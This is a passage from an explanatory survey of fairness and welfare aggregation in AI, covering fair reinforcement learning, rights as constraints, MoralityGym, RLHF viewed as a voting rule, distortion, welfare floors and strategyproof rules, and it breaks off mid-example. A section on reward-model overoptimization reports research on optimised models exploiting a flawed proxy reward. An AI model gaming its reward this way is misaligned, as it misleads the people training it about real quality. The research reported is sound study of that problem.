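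The usual solution is to keep a running total, R, of what each person has received and treat it as part of the situation. The reward for a step with benefits r is then the change in welfare, W(R + r) − W(R). Serving Ana and then Ben earns 0 and then 1, while serving Ana twice earns 0 both times. These rewards add up to the final welfare minus the starting welfare, so an ordinary learning algorithm can maximise final welfare by maximising total reward.

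The agent needs this memory only if the designer judges actual results rather than expected totals. A coin toss at each step equalises Ana's and Ben's expected totals without memory, although half the time the agent serves the same person twice. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Weng and Zimmer, 2020) proves that, for expected totals, a policy that uses only the current state can do as well as any other, provided that it can randomise.

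### Learning with Nash welfare

Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, score the results of each run, because they don't want to call a policy fair if it is unfair in every run. They adapted Q-learning, which keeps a table of the future reward to expect from each action in each situation, so that each entry holds one forecast per person. The agent adds each person's forecast to the reward that person has already received, then takes the action that gives the highest welfare. After serving Ana once, it serves Ben, because serving Ana again would give (2, 0), with a welfare of 0, while serving Ben gives (1, 1), with a welfare of 1.

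In two simulated environments, this method achieved substantially higher Nash welfare than the best fixed weighted sum, the best random mixture of policies that each favour one person, and the same table used without running totals. For n people, the table needs only n times as much memory as it would for one. But its forecasts can't depend on what people already have, so the agent accounts for past inequality only when it picks its next action.

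Fan and colleagues prove that the learning converges, but also that getting arbitrarily close to the best result is NP-hard. Their proof uses an agent that hands out items one at a time. Finding its best policy means finding the division of the items with the highest Nash welfare, which is known to be hard even to approximate. Just 20 items can be divided among three people in about 3.5 billion ways. The difficulty comes from judging actual results, since an efficient method exists for judging expected totals.

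An agent that learns by trial and error also loses welfare while it learns. In *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2022) studied this loss, called regret, by comparing the agent with one that follows the best fair policy from the start. Under Nash welfare, the unavoidable regret grows exponentially with the number of people. Mandal also showed that Nash welfare is the only objective that satisfies four proposed axioms of fairness, so the objective with the strongest case in that framework can lead to very large welfare losses during learning.

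### Deep learning with Gini weights

A table is impractical when there are too many situations to list. In a 2020 paper, Siddique and colleagues instead trained neural networks to maximise a generalised Gini function of expected totals. They adapted three standard algorithms, PPO, A2C and DQN, and tested them in three domains. They found that the fairest policy from the starting point may not be the fairest from a later state, so an agent that reconsiders there has a reason to abandon its plan.

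The designer of such a system has to choose the Gini weights before training and train again to change them. In June 2026, Siddique and colleagues removed the need to retrain by using a network that takes the weights as an input. One training run then covers many weightings, whereas the portfolio method described earlier stores a few separate policies.

One of their examples shows what running totals add. Two people have received 10 and 0, and the weights are 0.8 for the worse off and 0.2 for the better off:

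| Action | Benefits | Score for benefits alone | Final totals | Score for final totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0, 10) | 2 | (10, 10) | 10 |
| Second | (5, 5) | 5 | (15, 5) | 7 |

An agent without running totals takes the second action and leaves the inequality in place.

They tested three versions of the network: a basic one, one with running totals, and one with both running totals and random choice. The domains were the conservation of sea otters and the abalone they eat, resource collection on a five-by-five grid, and advertising for seven products. Their methods reached the highest Gini welfare in all three. They also measured hypervolume, which reflects the range and quality of the trade-offs a set of policies offers. On this measure, the best version scored 24.4 on the resource grid, against 17.5 for the best rival, but its leads in the other two domains were smaller than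 the variation between runs. The network has four hidden layers of 256 units, the same as one of its rivals, so the added flexibility doesn't require a larger model.

### Adjusting a trained policy

In August 2026, Siddique and colleagues proposed a system that corrects an already trained policy as it runs. A second network, the *critic*, uses the current state and the running totals to estimate how much each action would add to Gini welfare. The agent multiplies the policy's probability for each action by e^(λq), where q is the critic's rescaled estimate and λ sets the strength of the correction. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

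Suppose the original policy takes action A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the critic scores A at −1 and B at +1. With λ at 1, the probabilities become 35% and 65%. If the original policy had taken B only 0.01% of the time, the correction would raise that to 0.07%. The correction can never introduce an action to which the original policy gives zero probability.

One test used a ten-by-ten grid with four crops that regrow at different rates. The table gives the total reward, followed by the reward from the least-harvested crop in brackets:

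| Algorithm | Trained on the total | Corrected as it runs | Trained on Gini welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 700 (0.01) | 804 (0.03) | 483 (52.12) |
| A2C | 600 (0.01) | 695 (0.02) | 614 (0.00) |
| DQN | 530 (0.09) | 639 (0.22) | 619 (0.05) |

The correction raised the total in every case and made the rewards somewhat more even, but the least-harvested crop still got almost nothing. The original policies probably harvested that crop so rarely that the correction could do little to change the result. Training on Gini welfare from the start, as in the 2020 paper, fixed this problem under PPO but not under the other two algorithms. The correction did better in the otter and abalone domain, where it produced the highest minimum populations of any method.

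The critic trained for 500,000 steps and the original policy for a million. Changing the Gini weights requires a new critic, though the designer can reuse the recorded runs. Siddique and colleagues set out to maximise the welfare of expected totals, but the critic's training rewards add up to the expected welfare of actual totals, which can favour a different policy.

### Forgetting the past

Running totals can grow without limit, which makes learning harder over long periods. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, multiply each person's total by a number γ between 0 and 1 before adding the latest benefit. If nobody can gain more than 1 per step, the total never exceeds 1/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, that limit is 100, and a benefit loses half its weight after about 69 steps. Without discounting, the total could reach 10,000 after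 10,000 steps.

A test of this used an agent that gives two items per step to two of ten people. Two of the ten always value the items highly, so an agent that looks only at the current step keeps favouring them. Every agent trained for a million steps, in episodes of 100 to 10,000 steps, and each setting was run ten times. Agents with full totals learned to share fairly in episodes of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps they did no better than agents with no memory. Discounted totals kept working, although the best γ depended on the welfare function. A value of 0.9 was enough for Nash welfare, but maximin needed 0.99 because its score changes only when the worst-off person's total does.

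When an episode's length is known, dividing the full totals by it would also keep them bounded, but each step would then barely change them.

Discounting the past also involves a moral judgment. In one of Kumar and Yeoh's examples, Alice is alone for ten steps before Bob joins. An agent that uses undiscounted totals gives Bob everything until he catches up, which seems unfair to Alice, who took nothing from him. But if Bob had been present all along and been passed over, he would have a strong claim to catch up, and discounting would gradually erase that claim. The totals are the same in both cases, so the agent also needs a record of who was present.

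Many agents also reset their totals at the end of each episode. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, give each agent a record that lasts across episodes and discounts the agent's own gains when that agent has been ahead. In one of their games, some agents must take a loss to pull a lever so that the others can leave a room. The same agents always took the loss when there was no record, but the agents shared the job once the record was added.

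### Whether rights should limit the total

Suppose a surgeon could kill one healthy person and use the organs to save five patients. If survival is worth 80 and death 0, killing leaves five people at 80 and one at 0, while refusing leaves one at 80 and five at 0. The utilitarian sum, leximin and the generalised Gini function all favour killing. Maximin and Nash welfare are indifferent because both outcomes include a 0.

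Every other function that meets the Pareto and anonymity conditions also ranks killing the healthy person above refusing. Suppose the healthy person and one patient swap the welfare levels they would have if the agent refused. By anonymity, the swapped outcome is just as good as refusing. Killing is better than the swapped outcome for the other four patients and worse for nobody, so by Pareto it ranks above the swapped outcome, and therefore above refusing. To protect the healthy person, a designer has to add something that isn't a function of welfare.

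Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that rights limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal. He reasoned that people lead separate lives, so patients' gains don't compensate a person who is killed to help them. Such limits also make an AI agent less dependent on accurate welfare forecasts, because it can obey a ban on killing patients without calculating anyone's welfare.

Consequentialists reply that the example leaves out important effects. If surgeons killed people for their organs, patients would avoid hospitals, and a full calculation would include the resulting deaths. They also find it puzzling that a strict limit on killing forbids one killing even when it would prevent five others. An absolute ban on risking anyone's death would forbid driving, so a designer has to choose a maximum acceptable risk, which is a trade-off. Many defenders of rights accept that a limit may be broken when enough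 lives are at stake, but then someone has to decide how many lives are enough.

The reply about hospitals is weaker for a program than for an ideal reasoner because it works only if the program predicts the loss of trust. A model with a short time horizon or a narrow list of affected people won't predict it. The argument about risk is harder to answer, and limits may therefore move some trade-offs to the design stage instead of removing them.

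### Programming a limit

A *constraint* removes the options that break a limit, and the agent chooses the highest-scoring option that remains. In the clinic case, an agent that maximises the sum without a constraint picks North. If nobody's welfare may fall below 25, the agent picks Centre, and if the minimum is 35, only South remains.

In constrained reinforcement learning, an agent usually maximises its expected reward while keeping its average cost at or below a set limit. If harming someone has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.05, a policy that harms someone in one run out of 20 satisfies the constraint. A designer who wants to forbid harm outright needs a different kind of constraint.

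*Ranked objectives* put one aim above another and use the lower aim only to break ties. Exact ties almost never happen when scores are finely measured, so the lower aim has almost no influence. Treating small differences as ties solves that problem but can make the agent's preferences circular. Suppose options A, B and C score 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 on safety and 10, 20 and 30 on welfare, and a safety difference of 0.01 or less counts as a tie. Then B beats A on welfare, C beats B on welfare, and A beats C on safety.

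A *permissibility check* looks at how an action brings about its results. Felix Lindner, Martin Mose Bentzen and Bernhard Nebel introduced one such system, HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents), in 2017. The designer describes a situation as a network of causes and effects, marks each result as good or bad, and lists what the agent intends. HERA can then apply several ethical principles to the same description. Its utilitarian principle permits an action if no alternative has a higher total. Its version of the doctrine of double effect permits an action only under these conditions:

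- The action isn't bad in itself.
- The agent intends a good result and no bad one.
- No bad result is a means to a good one.
- The good results outweigh the bad ones.

In the standard trolley problem, switching the trolley to a track with one person on it passes, because the five people on the main track would be just as safe if the side track were empty. Pushing a man in front of the trolley fails, because his body stops it. The answer depends heavily on how the designer describes the case. Listing "the man blocks the track" and "the man dies" as separate results could make his death look like a side effect.

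### MoralityGym

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents 98 trolley-style problems that test how well learning agents follow ranked norms. An agent moves around a grid, where it can pull levers and push people, animals or robots. It earns 100 points for reaching its goal, loses 1 per step, and loses 100 if it is harmed. A separate score from 0 to 1 measures how well it follows the norms.

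The score is a weighted average in which higher norms have far larger weights. The lowest norm has a weight of 1. With the default precision of 0.01, each norm above it gets 100 times the sum of all the lower weights plus one. Two norms therefore have weights of 200 and 1, and a third on top would have 20,200. In one problem, five people die if the agent does nothing, three die if it pulls a lever, and one dies if it pushes a bystander. The scores follow from the formula:

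| Action | Score if avoiding personal harm ranks first | Score if minimising deaths ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 0.004 | 0.796 |

If avoiding personal harm ranks first, saving two lives by pulling the lever raises the score by only 0.002. A reader can therefore infer a lot about how often the agent pushed someone from an average score of 0.93 on such a problem, but almost nothing about how many people died.

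Rosen and colleagues compared four trained agents with one that moved at random. One learned only from the task reward. Another also lost points for breaking norms. The remaining two, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, used constrained reinforcement learning. These are four of the 14 published comparisons:

| Problem and top priority | Task reward only | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | Penalty for breaking norms | Random |
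|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push or switch, no personal harm | 0.413 | 0.347 | 0.704 | 0.931 | 0.467 |
| Push or switch, fewest humans harmed | 0.163 | 0.037 | 0.873 | 0.946 | 0.249 |
| Several levers, fewest humans harmed | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.470 | 0.786 | 0.051 |
| Push, switch or self-sacrifice, no personal harm | 0.192 | 0.625 | 0.849 | 0.996 | 0.955 |

The agent with the penalty did best in all 14. Random movement beat the agent trained only on the task in 12 and beat CPO in two, probably because a randomly moving agent rarely pushes anyone. The results count against the two constrained methods, but they don't show that a penalty can reliably replace a limit, since an expert had to design the penalty for these problems.

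Training penalizes the agent only once per episode for breaking a norm such as "do not push", so a second push adds no penalty under that norm, although the extra deaths may still count under a separate one. Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that a strict ranking can't represent a dilemma between two norms of equal force.

### When every option breaks a limit

Suppose the clinic's designer requires a welfare of at least 50 for everyone. No site meets this, so the system needs a fallback, and reasonable ones disagree:

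- Minimising the largest shortfall picks South, where everyone is 10 short.
- Minimising the total shortfall picks Centre, where only Chloe falls short, by 20. The total is 30 at South and 40 at North.
- Minimising the number of people below 50 leaves North and Centre tied with one each, and the utilitarian sum then picks North.

The fallback amounts to another welfare function, and it takes over in cases where the stakes are often highest. Doing nothing doesn't avoid the problem, because in the trolley problem five people die if the agent doesn't act. Asking a person works only if there is time. If the limits are ranked, as in MoralityGym, the agent can work out which one to break first, but the ranking doesn't help when two people have the same right and the agent can respect only one person's.

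### Maximising a flawed proxy

Scores always contain some error, so an agent that picks the option with the highest score tends to pick one whose score is too high. Suppose every option is worth 50, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10. The highest-scoring of ten options will score about 65 on average, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 about 82, but each is still worth only 50. Searching through more options achieves nothing in this case, and it does harm when the options with inflated scores also make people worse off.

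Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They studied reward models, the networks used in RLHF to predict which answers people will prefer. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people's true preferences. They trained smaller reward models on its outputs as proxies, then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy, either by picking the best of many answers or by reinforcement learning.

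As the optimisation continued, the proxy's score kept rising, while the large model's score peaked and then fell. When the researchers picked the best of many answers, the gain in the large model's score roughly followed d(α − βd), where d measures how far the answers have moved from the original model's, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks when d is α/2β and disappears at twice that distance. Larger proxies and more training data made the problem less severe. In reinforcement learning, a penalty for moving away from the original model worked no better than stopping early. The experiment shows how optimising a proxy can eventually lower the score it was meant to raise, but because the large model only imitates human judgment, it doesn't show where the peak would be for real people.

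To find that peak, a designer needs a separate measure that the agent isn't trained to raise, because the proxy score is still rising when the agent passes it. Mohamed and colleagues also needed additional measures when they compared groups of agents by total reward. The most productive groups often left one agent with almost nothing, so the researchers also reported the lowest individual reward and used Nash welfare alongside the total to choose between designs.

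## Taking the weights from people's judgments

Somebody has to choose the numbers in a welfare function, such as Gini weights or the p in a p-mean. A designer can ask people to choose between pairs of cases and infer the values that best explain their answers, instead of arguing for them from theory.

The usual tool is the *Bradley–Terry model*. If u(x) is the value a person places on option x, the model predicts that the person picks x over y with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(u(x) − u(y)))). If u(x) exceeds u(y) by 0, 1 or 3, the probability is 50%, 73% or 95%. The designer describes each option by features, such as a patient's age, and assumes that u is a weighted sum of them. The designer then looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most likely.

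### Crashes, kidneys and food donations

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018), Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues derived weights from answers given on the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. They fitted a set of weights to the answers of each of 1.3 million visitors and averaged the sets to make a single model. Given a new dilemma, this model predicts which option would win if every visitor voted. Its prediction matched the result of a vote among the individual visitors' models about 98% of the time when there were two options and 95% when there were ten.

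Those figures show that the average summarises the individual models well, but they don't test how well the models describe the visitors. The 18 million choices come to about 14 per visitor, fewer than the number of weights to estimate. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, the 2026 paper by Zachary Wojtowicz and colleagues, fitted similar models to Moral Machine visitors with about 69 choices each. The models predicted only 60% of the choices held back for testing, and their probabilities were so overconfident that a constant prediction of 50% would have scored better. Errors like these partly cancel in an average over a million people, but they matter more for any rule meant to protect particular individuals.

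Rachel Freedman and colleagues used learned weights more cautiously in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020). A kidney exchange matches patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them, and several sets of matches often produce the same number of transplants. The algorithm maximised the number of transplants and used the weights only to break ties. The weights came from a survey in which participants chose between invented patients who differed in age, drinking habits and general health. The most favoured patient, a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank, got a weight of 1. The same patient at 70 got 0.07, and the least favoured got about 0.003.

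That restriction was wise, because the scores measure how often people agree rather than how much is at stake. A score of 0.07 means participants would choose the 30-year-old about 93% of the time. If a program used the scores as welfare weights, saving one 30-year-old would count for more than saving fourteen 70-year-olds, which nobody in the survey endorsed.

In WeBuildAI (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues let the people involved in a food charity design its allocation rule. The charity, 412 Food Rescue in Pittsburgh, sends surplus food to local organisations. Staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations took part, and the data include 19 participants who made 45 comparisons each, using features such as local poverty, distance and the date of the last donation. Each participant's model ranks the possible recipients of a new donation, and the Borda rule combines the rankings.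 The system also needed a separate decision about how much each group's votes should count, and participants gave staff 46%, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%.

People also answer inconsistently. In the kidney survey that Wojtowicz and colleagues analysed, participants changed their choice on about 7% of repeated questions, so no model could predict more than 93% of those answers. Learned weights can also include prejudice. The Moral Machine's characters include executives, criminals and homeless people, so a model trained on people's answers may learn to value a homeless person's life less. That would violate anonymity, and a designer who wants to keep that condition has to impose it regardless of the survey results.

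### Reward models as voting rules

Developers who use RLHF also combine people's judgments, usually without saying how. They fit a single reward model to many raters' pooled comparisons, so if the raters disagree, the fitted reward is a compromise between them.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the compromise is the Borda rule when data is unlimited and each answer has its own reward. Under these conditions, the Bradley–Terry fit makes each answer's predicted average win rate equal its actual one, so the reward model ranks answers by how often they beat a randomly drawn alternative.

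The Borda rule favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers that divide them, but adding a near-copy of one answer can change which answer ranks first. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer X to answer Y, so X wins. The developers then add Z, a paraphrase of Y that everyone finds slightly worse. X still wins 60% of its comparisons, but Y wins 40% against X and all of them against Z, an average of 70%, so Y now ranks first. This matters because language models constantly produce paraphrases. One remedy is to give less weight to answers that have many similar answers, but somebody must then define how similar two answers are.

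A real reward model can't give every answer a separate reward, because it has to generalise to answers nobody has rated. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model linear in fixed features may rank Y above X even though every rater prefers X. The model has to fit all the comparisons with the same few weights, and it may rank the unanimous pair wrongly if that fits the others better.

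Pooled comparisons also lack information that some welfare functions need. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to everyone, while another is worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. Nash welfare ranks the first answer higher, but raters split evenly between them, just as they would if everybody were indifferent. With only one comparison per person, no method can distinguish these two populations. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough under some conditions, provided the developer records which comparisons came from the same person.

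### How much welfare the comparisons lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much welfare can be lost because of this missing information. A training method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average welfare to the average welfare the method delivers. The best possible distortion is 1. A distortion of 5 means users could end up with only a fifth of the highest achievable average welfare.

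In their model, each person's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1. A number β measures how reliably people choose the answer that is better for them, so the difference in the Bradley–Terry formula for answers x and y becomes β(u(x) − u(y)). Suppose answer A has utility 1 for 30% of users and 0 for the rest, while answer B has utility 0.1 for the other 70% and 0 for the first group. Average welfare is 0.30 under A and 0.07 under B. If β is 10, the first group almost always chooses A, and the others choose B 73% of the time. B therefore wins 51% of the comparisons, and a method that picks the winner produces less than a quarter of the welfare that A would.

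The curve in the Bradley–Terry formula causes this. A preference ten times as strong can't make someone ten times as likely to choose an answer, because probabilities stop at 100%. The problem is worse with more decisive raters, because their weak and strong preferences produce the same choices.

*Nash learning from human feedback* also trains on comparisons, but without the reward model used in RLHF. It searches for a policy whose answers people prefer, on average, at least half the time over those of any rival policy. (It is unrelated to Nash welfare or Nash voting.) If majorities prefer North to Centre, Centre to South and South to North by equal margins, the resulting policy picks each a third of the time.

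The formulas in Gölz and colleagues give these worst cases when the model can move as far as it likes from its original behaviour:

| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning | RLHF, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Nash learning's distortion is (β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)), or about β/2 when β is large. No method that uses one comparison per person can guarantee lower distortion. RLHF's distortion is at most the square of Nash learning's. Its true worst case is below this bound but grows at least as fast as β.

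In practice, developers penalise a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, which makes RLHF's worst-case distortion much larger. Suppose most comparisons involve an answer C, which the original model almost never gives. Most users like C best, get a little value from A and get none from B, while a tiny minority loves B. The minority's choices make B lose to C slightly less often than A does, so B gets a higher reward than A. Because the penalty keeps the model from switching to C, training moves nearly all its answers to B, although A gives users far more welfare on average. In such cases, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. Nash learning keeps its earlier guarantee because it uses the direct comparison between A and B.

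These are worst cases, and results for real populations may be better. The model also assumes that β is the same for everyone, which brings back the problem of interpersonal comparison. A person who answers decisively by temperament looks the same in the data as someone with a lot at stake.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Low distortion protects the average user, but a minority can do badly even when the average is high. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), by Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues, addresses this by sorting raters into groups with similar preferences, fitting a reward model to each group and training the language model to maximise the expected reward of the worst-off group. In their experiments, this raised average win rates by more than 16% over ordinary RLHF and minority groups' win rates by more than 33%, without making the majority groups worse off.

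The two approaches have different aims. In the example with A and B, a MaxMin system that knew everyone's utilities would give answer A one time in eleven, leaving each group with a welfare of about 0.09. That average is slightly higher than from always giving B, but far below the 0.30 from always giving A. Because the minority gains much more from A than the majority gains from B, making their welfare equal loses most of the welfare A could provide.

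Maximin also needs a common zero, as in the clinic case, but Bradley–Terry rewards don't have one. Adding 5 to all of one group's rewards doesn't affect that group's predicted choices, but it can change which group counts as worst off.

### The impact vector

Wojtowicz and colleagues measure each person's welfare relative to what they would get if the system decided by tossing a coin. This lets them describe a deployed model's effect on everyone with a single list of numbers.

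Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe advise a food charity whose system chooses between two organisations, A and B. Two kinds of decision come up equally often. In the first, A scores 4 points higher than B on need but 2 points lower on convenience. In the second, A scores 2 points higher on need but 4 points lower on convenience. Ana weights need at 4 and convenience at 0, Ben weights them at 0 and 1, and Chloe weights both at 1. The paper assumes that a person's utility is linear, meaning a weighted sum of features like these. In the first decision, choosing A rather than B is therefore worth 4 × 4 = 16 to Ana, −2 to Ben and 4 − 2 = 2 to Chloe.

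Write α for the list of A's leads over B in a decision, θₙ for person n's weights and q for the probability that the model picks A. Averaged over decisions, the model's effect on person n, compared with tossing a coin, is

Uₙ = average of (α · θₙ)(q − ½)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Person n's weights are the same in every decision, so they can come outside the average:

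Uₙ = θₙ · ψ, where ψ = average of α(q − ½)

The list ψ is the model's *impact vector*, which gives how much more of each feature the model delivers than a coin flip would. A model that always chooses A delivers 1.5 more need and 1.5 less convenience, so its impact vector is (1.5, −1.5). Ana's welfare is then 4 × 1.5 = 6 and Ben's is −1.5.

Welfare depends on a model's internal parameters in a complicated way, because the probabilities follow a curve. But it is linear in the impact vector, so if one model's vector is halfway between those of two others, each person's welfare under that model is halfway between their welfare under the other two. The possible impact vectors form a convex shape with flat sides, and finding the one with the highest weighted sum of welfare is a standard linear programming problem. The paper cites Harsanyi's theorem to justify using a weighted sum.

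| Rule | Picks A, first decision | Picks A, second decision | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 100% | 100% | 6 | −1.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Sum, with nobody below 0 | 100% | 25% | 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| Maximin | 83% | 0% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 2.17 |
| Pooled RLHF | 67% | 33% | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 1.17 |

The last row assumes that all three label equally often and always choose what they prefer. Ana and Chloe choose A in the first decision, but only Ana does in the second. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the fitted model has the same impact as a system that answers each question by picking a labeller at random and copying that person's choice. When the fit is as good as possible, the model's choices match the labellers' average choices along every feature, and the impact vector depends only on those averages. The proof requires each question to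 be as common in training as it is in use. Ana's preference for A in the first decision is eight times as strong as Ben's for B, but their choices count equally.

This is compatible with the earlier result that RLHF ends up always giving the Borda winner, because the two results describe different amounts of optimisation. A system that reproduces the fitted probabilities acts like a random labeller, while one that maximises the reward always picks the top answer. In the example from Gölz and colleagues' model, the first system would give answer A 49% of the time, for an average welfare of 0.18, and the second would always give B, for an average of 0.07.

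### Welfare floors

The utilitarian sum leaves Ben worse off than a coin toss would. A designer can prevent this with a *welfare floor*, a minimum that each person's welfare must reach. Because welfare is linear in the impact vector, the floor adds only linear constraints, and the problem remains a linear program.

A system that must respect floors acts like one that maximises a weighted sum with extra weight on anyone who would otherwise fall below their floor. In the charity example, a floor of 0 raises Ben's weight from 1 to 1.5. At that weight, A and B are tied in the second decision, so the system can pick A 25% of the time, which leaves Ben at exactly 0. Ana and Chloe are already above the floor and get no extra weight.

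The floor can also be set so that each person loses at most a given share of the best welfare they could have had. If it is set at the highest level that everyone can reach at once, the result is maximin. In another version, people are expected to accept a personal loss only if society gains enough in return.

Zero is a convenient minimum, but meeting it doesn't always mean much. If one of two medical answers would injure the patient, a system that gives that answer 40% of the time does better than a coin flip and so meets the minimum. Someone still has to judge which harms are acceptable.

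### Rules that reward honesty

People who know that their judgments will train a system may exaggerate them. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two raters score an answer 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves a 3. The average is 5, but the third rater can pull it down to 4 by reporting 0. If the system uses the median, the result is 6 either way, so the third rater gains nothing by exaggerating.

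Pooled RLHF rewards a similar exaggeration. In the example with answers A and B, the majority chooses B 73% of the time because its preference is weak. If it always chose B, B would win 70% of the comparisons instead of 51%.

Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a family of *strategyproof* rules, under which nobody can gain by misreporting. Each person votes for A or B on every question, and the probability of choosing A never falls when somebody switches to A. Exaggerating doesn't help because only the direction of a preference counts. One such rule is *random dictatorship*, which follows one person picked at random. A single model can match its expected effect on everyone's welfare, exactly or as closely as the designer likes, by giving different answers with the right probabilities. Pooled RLHF approaches a rule in the strategyproof family as labellers become perfectly decisive.

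A random dictatorship ignores strength of preference, so it usually follows the majority even when a few people care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose. As a result, its worst-case distortion has no upper limit.

Welfare floors take account of how strong people's preferences are, but they can reward lying. If Ben claimed to dislike helping needy areas, with weights of −1 on need and 1 on convenience, a floor of 0 would stop the system from ever picking A in the second decision. His true welfare would rise from 0 to 0.5, while the group's total would fall from 3.75 to 3.5. A designer who adopts floors therefore needs evidence about people's preferences that those people have little reason to distort.

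### Tests on four sets of choices

The largest test used a set of more than 200,000 judgments of chatbot answers from five countries. Wojtowicz and colleagues kept the 2,387 annotators with at least 20 judgments each, reduced the answers to 15 features and estimated each person's weights. The utilitarian sum, pooled RLHF and the random dictatorship each left some annotators worse off than a coin toss would have. Floors removed these harms but lowered average welfare, and stricter floors lowered it more. Most of that loss came from protecting a small number of people.

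The other three datasets covered kidney allocation, the WeBuildAI food donations and the Moral Machine. The majority margin in this table is the average gap between the shares of people on each side of a question, from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity:

| Choices about | Choices per person | Correctly predicted | Majority margin | Welfare lost by random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 480 | 87.8% | 0.66 | 15.7% |
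| Chatbot answers | 57 | 74.5% | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 45 | 79.5% | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Crashes | 69 | 60.1% | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The loss, measured against the utilitarian sum, is larger where people disagree more. None of the four is close to the worst case, in which the loss has no limit, but a loss of 42% is still substantial. All these welfare figures are calculated from the fitted weights, so the crash figures deserve little confidence, because the models predict so few of the choices.

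The paper notes that the guarantees hold only approximately if training changes how the model represents its answers, or if the features leave out something people care about. The designer also has to know roughly which questions the system will face. Fifteen features were convenient for the demonstration but may be too few in practice. To test the linear assumption, the researchers added squared features, which let a gain matter less as it grows. This improved predictions on both measures only for kidneys. Where people's utilities followed the curved version, acting on the linear one would lose between 0.9% and 4.0% of welfare.

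A finer analysis, which estimated how including each person's data changes everyone else's welfare, was less stable. When the researchers repeated it on two random halves of the data, the two sets of results correlated at 0.90 for kidneys but only 0.39 for chatbot answers and 0.08 for crashes. Averages over thousands of annotators can be informative even if the data can't show whose inclusion harms whom.

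### Reading the weights off an existing policy

Weights can also come from an institution's past decisions. An institution might give a household priority in a programme because the household would benefit more or because the institution values its welfare more highly. In *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022), Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight use machine learning to estimate how much each household benefits, then find the welfare weights that would explain the programme's ranking of households.

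Suppose a programme ranks households by weight times benefit and treats two of them as tied. If the first would gain 20 and the second 10, the first must have half the weight of the second.

They applied the method to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that gave cash to poor families. The programme gave priority to indigenous households, but those households also benefited so much more than others that the ranking implied a lower weight on their welfare. An auditor who looked only at who got the money would have inferred a higher weight.

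Implied weights are consistent with a policy, but they don't show what its designers believed, because the officials may not have known who would benefit most. The hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would probably appear to put less weight on Black patients' health, but the cause was a badly chosen proxy. Auditing implied weights is useful for finding patterns that somebody should have to defend, but a designer who copied the weights into a new system might also copy a mistake.

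### Whether a poll can replace a moral theory

Seth Baum argued in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that designers still have to take sides in ethics when they learn weights from people's judgments, because society has no single aggregate view for a machine to discover. Part of the appeal of learned weights is that they seem to avoid this. Designers have to settle *standing* (whose views count), *measurement* (how to find out those views) and *aggregation* (how to combine them). They can't leave these decisions to the AI, because a system told to ask people who should count still needs to know which people to ask. Some possible answers would be disastrous. Baum adds that other approaches to machine ethics face similar questions, such as whether future generations count, and that the answers may matter more than whether a designer uses polling.

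Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik, who made a similar argument earlier, add that polling often makes the moral choice harder to see. RLHF is evidence for this, because developers who pool comparisons to train a chatbot have adopted something close to the Borda rule, and many may never have considered whether they wanted it.

Baum and Slavkovik name Conitzer and colleagues as opponents, but both say that developers must decide who gives feedback, in what form and how to combine it. Conitzer and colleagues see this as a reason to use social choice theory, which has studied such questions for decades. They propose choosing raters the way some governments choose citizens' assemblies, so that the raters represent the people a system affects. A panel would then rank each set of answers, and an explicit, published rule would combine the rankings before training begins. Small children and animals might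 need representatives. Conitzer and colleagues expect broader input to make systems fairer, catch more factual errors and win more public acceptance.

One of their own examples shows what remains unsettled. Twenty-three voters rank three options as follows:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
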